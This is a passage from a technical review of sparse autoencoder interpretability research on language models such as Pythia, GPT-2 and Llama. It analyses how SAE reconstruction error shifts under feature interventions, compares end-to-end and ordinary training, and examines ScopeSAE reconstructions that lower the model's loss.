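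Changes in the error might also explain why Ameisen and colleagues often could not alter the model's output by setting a feature to zero. They had to push it to a negative multiple of its original value instead. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. If the errors carry part of a mechanism, removing the mechanism's features leaves that part in place.

### How the error moves

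In the Pythia experiment described earlier, Li measured the change in the error directly by removing each active feature in turn at 512 positions in ordinary text. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers, removing a feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Weakening a feature by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

Small changes can have this effect because some unselected features score just below the TopK cutoff. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length one, and the SAE can select only one of them.

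| | Activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00A + 0.99B | 1.00A | 0.99B |
| After | 0.98A + 1.01B | 1.01B | 0.98A |
| Change | −0.02A + 0.02B | −1.00A + 1.01B | 0.98A − 0.99B |

The activation hardly changes, but the reconstruction changes a lot because one feature replaces the other. The error therefore changes by almost the same amount in the opposite direction.

Li found the same pattern in the Pythia SAEs. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. The reconstruction changed 1.41 to 1.82 times as much as the activation, and the median cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.27 to 0.50. With a ratio of 1.6 and a cosine similarity of 0.4, for example, the error has to change by √(1 + 1.6² − 2 × 1.6 × 0.4), or about 1.5, times as much as the activation. Treating the error as constant therefore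 describes these SAEs poorly.

### Better coefficients, worse predictions

An ordinary attribution graph between two SAEs keeps the original selection of features, so it misses any feature that enters or leaves the selection. Li proposed the margin graph, which predicts every feature's new score and then reapplies the TopK rule. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted change of coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change scores 1.

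These same better coefficients did worse than a prediction of no change when Li held the error at its old value in the verb test described earlier. The prompts had the form "The author near the cabinets". Li weakened or removed single features at layer 3, then inserted the predicted coefficients at layer 4 of the undisturbed model. The table shows how far, on average, the predicted change in the gap between the right and wrong verb forms was from the actual change, over 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable effect.

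| Inserted at layer 4 | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph's coefficients, old error | 0.146 |
| The same plus some random features, old error | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new coefficients, old error | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's coefficients, old error | 0.285 |

With the old error kept, even the exact new coefficients did worse than predicting no change. They reproduce the effect perfectly when the new error is used too, so the failure comes from keeping the old error. In the example with A and B, the new coefficients plus the old error give 2.00B and no A, while the real activation has about equal amounts of both. The ordinary graph avoids this problem because it leaves out both the jump and the change in the error that cancels it.

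The same thing happened when Li predicted coefficients two layers ahead. When Li passed on only the exact change in the middle SAE's features, the median prediction error was 0.996, about the same as predicting no change. It fell to 0.029 when Li passed on the full change in the activation, which includes the change in the SAE's error.

### What the movement can show

We would expect introduced error to change in a way that cancels a jump in the features, because the SAE's selection rule produces the jump. The cancellation does not show that the error has a separate role in the network's computation.

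It does not show that the error is empty either. In the example, the error held 0.99B before the change, and B was a real feature that later layers might read. Suppose instead that B was never in the activation and scored highly only through interference. The error would then change from 0 to 0.98A − 1.01B, which again cancels the jump. Both cases are introduced error in Engels and colleagues' equation, because the dictionary contains B and gives it a wrong coefficient. But the old error contained something the network could use in the first case, and was 0 in the second.

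A change in the error that does not cancel a jump in the reconstruction is also weak evidence by itself that the network uses the error. A TopK SAE with 16 active features can change its reconstruction along only 16 directions while the same features stay selected. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so almost any change in the activation will also change the error. Noise from interference would change too, since it depends on which features are active. To show that the change in the error matters, an experimenter has to find an effect on the output that the changes in the features do not explain.

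Li's results for small changes suggest that movement of the SAE error has an effect. When Li weakened a feature by 10%, the next SAE usually kept the same selection of features, and on ordinary text the ordinary graph's coefficients were nearly exact, with a median error of 0.017. In the verb test, predictions from these coefficients were still off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.103 for predicting no change. If the coefficients were nearly exact in this test too, most of the 0.054 must come from movement of the SAE error, which either adds to the features' effect or corrects it.

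This evidence is limited to 566 interventions with one pair of SAEs on one task. Li kept only interventions with a noticeable effect, and these may have changed the selection more often than a typical 10% reduction would.

The error could also contain features that the dictionary already has. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one SAE's attribution graph from another's. All of the second SAE's features together recovered 85% of the graph, but only 47% was recovered with the features it had selected. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features nearest the cutoff made up 73% of the difference, while adding back a random tenth made up 11%. So one SAE's active features often correspond to features that another SAE leaves just below its cutoff, and therefore in its error. An SAE that allowed more active features could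 recover them, so this part of the error would not support Smolensky's thesis even if the network uses it.

ReLU SAEs give a clearer view because their coefficients do not jump. In the one ReLU pair that Li measured, the reconstruction accounted for a median of only 38% of the activation's change, along the direction of that change. The error accounted for the other 62%, although it made up only about 22% of the variance at that layer. Shrinkage does not obviously explain this. In the simple case described earlier, it subtracts a constant from each coefficient, so a change in an active feature's strength should still appear in full in the reconstruction.

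The 62% may partly reflect the small number of directions available. The first SAE in this pair had about 87 active features per position. If the second had as many, their directions would capture only about 17% of a random change in 512 dimensions. The reconstruction captured more than that, so the model's response was partly concentrated on the active features, but most of it lay outside their directions.

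Li did not run the verb test on the ReLU pair. Inserting the pair's exact new coefficients while keeping the old error would measure how much of the effect on the verb depends on the change in the error, in a case where there is almost no jump for the error to cancel.

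## Autoencoders trained to keep what affects the output

Most of the SAEs in the experiments so far were trained to reproduce activations, so their training gave no special weight to the variation that the model uses. If much of an activation is noise that later layers filter out, an SAE trained to preserve the model's output should be able to drop more of the activation without doing more damage to the output. These SAEs provide the best evidence that much of the error is noise.

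### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small without penalising reconstruction error at all. They put each reconstruction into the running model and compared the resulting next-token probabilities, ŷ, with the original ones, y. The two kinds of SAE minimise

ordinary: ‖x − Sae(x)‖² + φ‖f(x)‖₁

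end-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f(x)‖₁

where φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The model's weights stay fixed. KL divergence measures the distance from the model's own output, not from the real text, so an end-to-end SAE gains nothing by predicting better than the model.

An SAE can match the network's output even if later layers compute that output differently than usual. Braun and colleagues trained a second version with an extra penalty on the squared difference between later layers' activations with and without the SAE inserted. This version still has no reconstruction penalty at its own layer. They then compared three layer 6 SAEs that did similar damage to the network's performance.

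| Training | Active features per token | Dictionary features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE raised the loss no more than the ordinary one did, while using only 40% as many active features. With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice the training data did not noticeably narrow the gap.

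The plain end-to-end SAE also reproduced the activations much less accurately, both at layer 6 and at every later layer, but its predictions were no worse. If the extra information it left out is noise, the ordinary SAE was using about 40 features per token to reproduce that noise. Braun and colleagues found one such direction. It had little effect on the output, and the ordinary SAE reproduced it faithfully, while the end-to-end version that matches later layers did not.

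### Harmless omissions and learned compensation

An omission can also be harmless because another error in the reconstruction cancels its effect, as in the earlier example with four directions. An ordinary SAE would produce such a cancellation only by chance, but end-to-end training rewards it on every token. A low KL divergence from an end-to-end SAE is therefore weaker evidence that the network ignores whatever is missing.

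The large error at later layers could still be noise. The residual stream carries forward whatever no layer removes, so noise that the reconstruction omits at layer 6 would also be missing from later activations. A better test would compare what each attention and MLP sublayer adds to the stream with and without the reconstruction. If the missing part is noise, these additions should hardly change.

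The version trained to match later layers' activations is better evidence that the error is noise, because the network is less likely to be reaching its output through a different computation. Its later activations were about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE's, although its reconstruction at layer 6 was worse. Some of the difference at layer 6 may be only in scale, and Gurnee found that changing an activation's length hardly affects GPT-2 small's output.

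When Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the error of end-to-end SAEs, the output barely changed until the push reached a length of about 50, then changed rapidly. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are typically about 82 apart. If these directions had no effect on later layers except through the normalisation of the vector, a longer push should also have changed the output little. The model therefore tolerates this error only up to a certain size. This is consistent with later layers using thresholds to filter out small disturbances, but also with a cancellation that works only near the distance at which the SAE learned it.

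Lee and Heimersheim also expected end-to-end features to affect the output more than ordinary ones, since their training favours whatever matters for prediction, but they found no such advantage. Among SAEs with about 30 active features, the plain end-to-end SAE's features had the least effect. They suspect that these features spread more evenly over all directions, including some the model is insensitive to.

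### A short correction at the end of training

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step requires running the whole model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added a KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this removed 20 to 50% of the rise in loss caused by the SAE, usually matching end-to-end training from the start. With 160 active features in Gemma, squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training, so the advantage of training on the output depends on how sparse the SAE is.

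Karvonen compared this with other repairs. One, from *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), makes small changes to the language model's weights and leaves the SAE unchanged. Another adds a small trainable adapter after the SAE's encoder. Each repair helped, but combining them brought little further gain. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE, which can change a weight matrix along only two directions, achieved more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

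That source is probably not missing information, because the adapters achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE, and an adapter that reads only what the encoder passes on cannot restore what the encoder dropped. It can correct the sizes and directions of the features that got through, or fill in features that usually accompany them. Taking 60% of Karvonen's range suggests that very roughly 12 to 30% of the damage came from the way the SAE wrote its features, which would make it introduced error.

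The other 50 to 80% of the damage remained after fine-tuning, even though the training favoured detail that affects the output over harmless detail. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole error is noise, because SAEs of these sizes, with this much training, still lost something the model uses.

Preserving the output better did not reliably improve the features either. On SAEBench, which tests how well dictionary features match known concepts, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs were better at detecting a concept with a single feature and at changing one fact about a subject without changing others. They were worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

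### Reconstructions that beat the original

The reconstructions in *ScopeSAE*, which predicted text better than the model's own activations, come from an SAE that chooses a layer for each token instead of working at a fixed one. It takes the gradient g of the next token's log probability with respect to the activation x at each layer, and gives the layer the score

s = g · x

Each layer's score estimates how much the log probability would fall if that layer's activation were zero. For each token, the method takes the activation from the layer with the highest score. A single TopK SAE learns to reconstruct all the chosen activations, and each reconstruction then replaces the original at the chosen layer. The paper calls the chosen activations a "prediction-relevant subspace", though they are a collection of vectors from different layers, not a subspace in the mathematical sense.

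In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, choosing among layers 3 to 11 and using 64 active features, the reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20. An ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. To explain the gain, the paper splits the SAE error e into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it:

e∥ = ((e · g) / (g · g)) g

e⊥ = e − e∥

The table gives the loss with each part restored. The last row follows from the reported gain of 0.20, assuming the same text was used throughout.

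| Activation the model receives | Equivalent to | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sae(x) | x without its error | 3.778 |
| Sae(x) + e∥ | x without e⊥ | 3.667 |
| Sae(x) + e⊥ | x without e∥ | 4.108 |
| Sae(x) + e∥ + e⊥ | x | about 3.98 |

Restoring the parallel part lowered the loss by 0.111, so the SAE had lost some useful information there. Restoring the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.330, so the paper credits the improvement to removing that part. The loss rose steadily as the researchers added the perpendicular part back in quarters, so the result does not depend on restoring it all at once. The result also changed little when they widened the parallel part from one direction to four by including gradients for other likely tokens.

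### Perpendicular to the gradient but not ignored

Almost all of the error is perpendicular to the gradient. The average absolute cosine similarity between the two was only 0.01, so the parallel part is typically about 1% as long as the error. A random vector in this model's 2,048 dimensions would average 0.018, so the errors of most SAEs would also be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, yet most SAEs make predictions worse.

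The paper's controls confirm that an omission does not help merely because it is perpendicular to the gradient. Ordinary TopK SAEs at each of the model's 16 layers raised the loss by between 0.07 and 0.39. Using the ScopeSAE rule to choose among these SAEs for each token still raised the loss by 0.08.

The model still responds to the omitted part. A small change d alters the log probability by about g · d, where g is the gradient, and this is zero when d is perpendicular to g. But the approximation fails for large changes. The perpendicular part altered the loss three times as much as the parallel part, so later layers respond to it in ways that the gradient at one point does not capture.

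Removing noise that the model tolerates should not change its output. If ScopeSAE removes noise, it is noise that the model fails to filter out. A description of the model that omitted this noise would be inaccurate, because it would describe a better predictor of text. In that sense the perpendicular part is functional, even though it makes the model's predictions worse.

The KL divergence also suggests a large change in the output. The paper reports 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the ordinary TopK SAE. These figures appear to be sums over 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 per token. ScopeSAE thus moved the model's predictions much further from the originals while making the correct token more likely on average.

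### Cleaning the activation or sharpening the guess

An SAE can add to an activation as well as remove things from it, so one trained to predict real text could act as an extra part of the model and directly improve its predictions. ScopeSAE could not learn to do this because it was trained on squared error and used the next token only to choose the layer. That choice could still have leaked information about the correct token, but the gain was almost the same, 0.21, when the model's own top guess replaced the correct token.

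Another experiment in the paper makes the cleaning explanation less likely. The researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder, adding a KL term to bring the output closer to the original model's. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, and the gain of 0.20 became a loss of 0.07. The encoder still passed on the same features with the same coefficients, so it discarded the same information. If discarding that information were enough to improve predictions, the improvement should have survived. The paper concludes that the gain depends on directions the decoder learned.

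The gain may come largely from making the model more confident. ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.438 on tokens where the model's top guess was correct, but raised it by 0.144 on the others. These figures and the overall average imply that the top guess was correct about 59% of the time.

Higher confidence alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the model always gives its top guess a probability of 20%, and the reconstruction raises this to 30% while shrinking all the other probabilities in proportion. The loss falls by ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, when the guess is right and rises by ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13, when it is wrong. With 59% of guesses right, the average loss falls by about 0.18, although the reconstruction has added no information and need not have removed any noise.

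The researchers describe the effect as sharpening predictions that the model already supports, and attribute the sharpening to noise removal. One way to test this would be to leave the activations alone and adjust the original model's temperature, a single number that controls how confident its predictions are, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. If the best temperature lowered the loss by about 0.20, there would be little reason to think that ScopeSAE had found noise in the activations.

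### Other models, other text and later words

The gain appeared in all four models tested. It was 0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.15 in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. The last figure means the correct token typically became about three times as likely, which is a very large effect to attribute to cleaner activations. For the first Llama model, the gain also held on FineWeb, another collection of web text, where it was 0.14, and tripling the training increased it slightly.

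All four models were tuned to follow instructions, but the tests used ordinary web text. Instruction tuning can change how confident a model is on such text, so the reconstructions might partly undo that change. Testing the untuned versions would help separate this effect from noise removal. The paper also tests whether changing individual features makes answers more helpful, but not whether the reconstructions improve performance on tasks such as answering questions.

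Information that doesn't help predict the next word may matter later. In "The athlete that the managers like", the word after "athlete" is "that", and the model needs the subject's number only when it predicts the main verb, which comes after "like". A gradient based on the next word would give this information little weight, and most of it could end up in the perpendicular part.

The average loss already includes any harm to later words in the same passage, because ScopeSAE replaces the activation at every position. But small gains on many easy words could hide serious harm to a few that depend on distant context. The gradient may also cover more than the next word. The paper defines it for the next word alone but computes it in a single backward pass, which for a whole passage normally sums the log probabilities of all its words. Replacing the activation at one position and measuring the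 loss separately for the next word and for later ones would show whether the discarded part is useful beyond the next word.

### The size of the error and its effect

In all these comparisons, the size of the error poorly predicted how much it harmed the model's performance. ScopeSAE left nearly twice as much normalised squared error as the ordinary TopK SAE (0.24 against 0.13), but its loss was lower.

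In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) looked for a relation between error and behaviour across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active features and recorded a behavioural score, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then tried to predict the effect of removing each subset by adding up the effects of removing its features individually.

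Ma and colleagues measured how often the predicted effect of a combination of features had the wrong sign, and how far the subset with the best predicted score fell short of the best subset they tested. Across three behaviours, the SAE's error (FVU) had correlations of −0.11 to 0.03 with these two measures, while a direct measure of how much the features interact had correlations of 0.20 to 0.43. An SAE with a smaller error was therefore no better for predicting what its features do in combination. However, they kept the SAE error in place throughout, so their result concerns the features that the SAE found and does not show whether the error itself matters.

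A small study from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, measured how the loss of two Pythia models changed when SAE reconstructions were inserted directly. It used TopK SAEs with eight active features in the models' middle layers. The SAE for Pythia-410M explained more of the variance than the one for Pythia-70M (96% versus 81%) but raised the loss more (76% versus 66%).

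The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, nearly all of it along one direction. Its squared error was almost four times as large as the smaller model's, but was a smaller fraction of the variance. Delisle and Tan found the same distortion with massive activations. Cosine similarity, which does not divide by the variance, was also worse for the larger model's reconstructions.

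The comparison between models is fragile, because the confidence intervals for the loss overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 active features and ten times as much training, the order reversed, with the loss rising by 8% in the larger model and 10% in the smaller one. The effect of longer training within the smaller model is clearer. Training its SAE with eight active features on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million reduced the unexplained variance by only 29%, from 0.193 to 0.137, but halved the increase in loss, from 66% to 33%.
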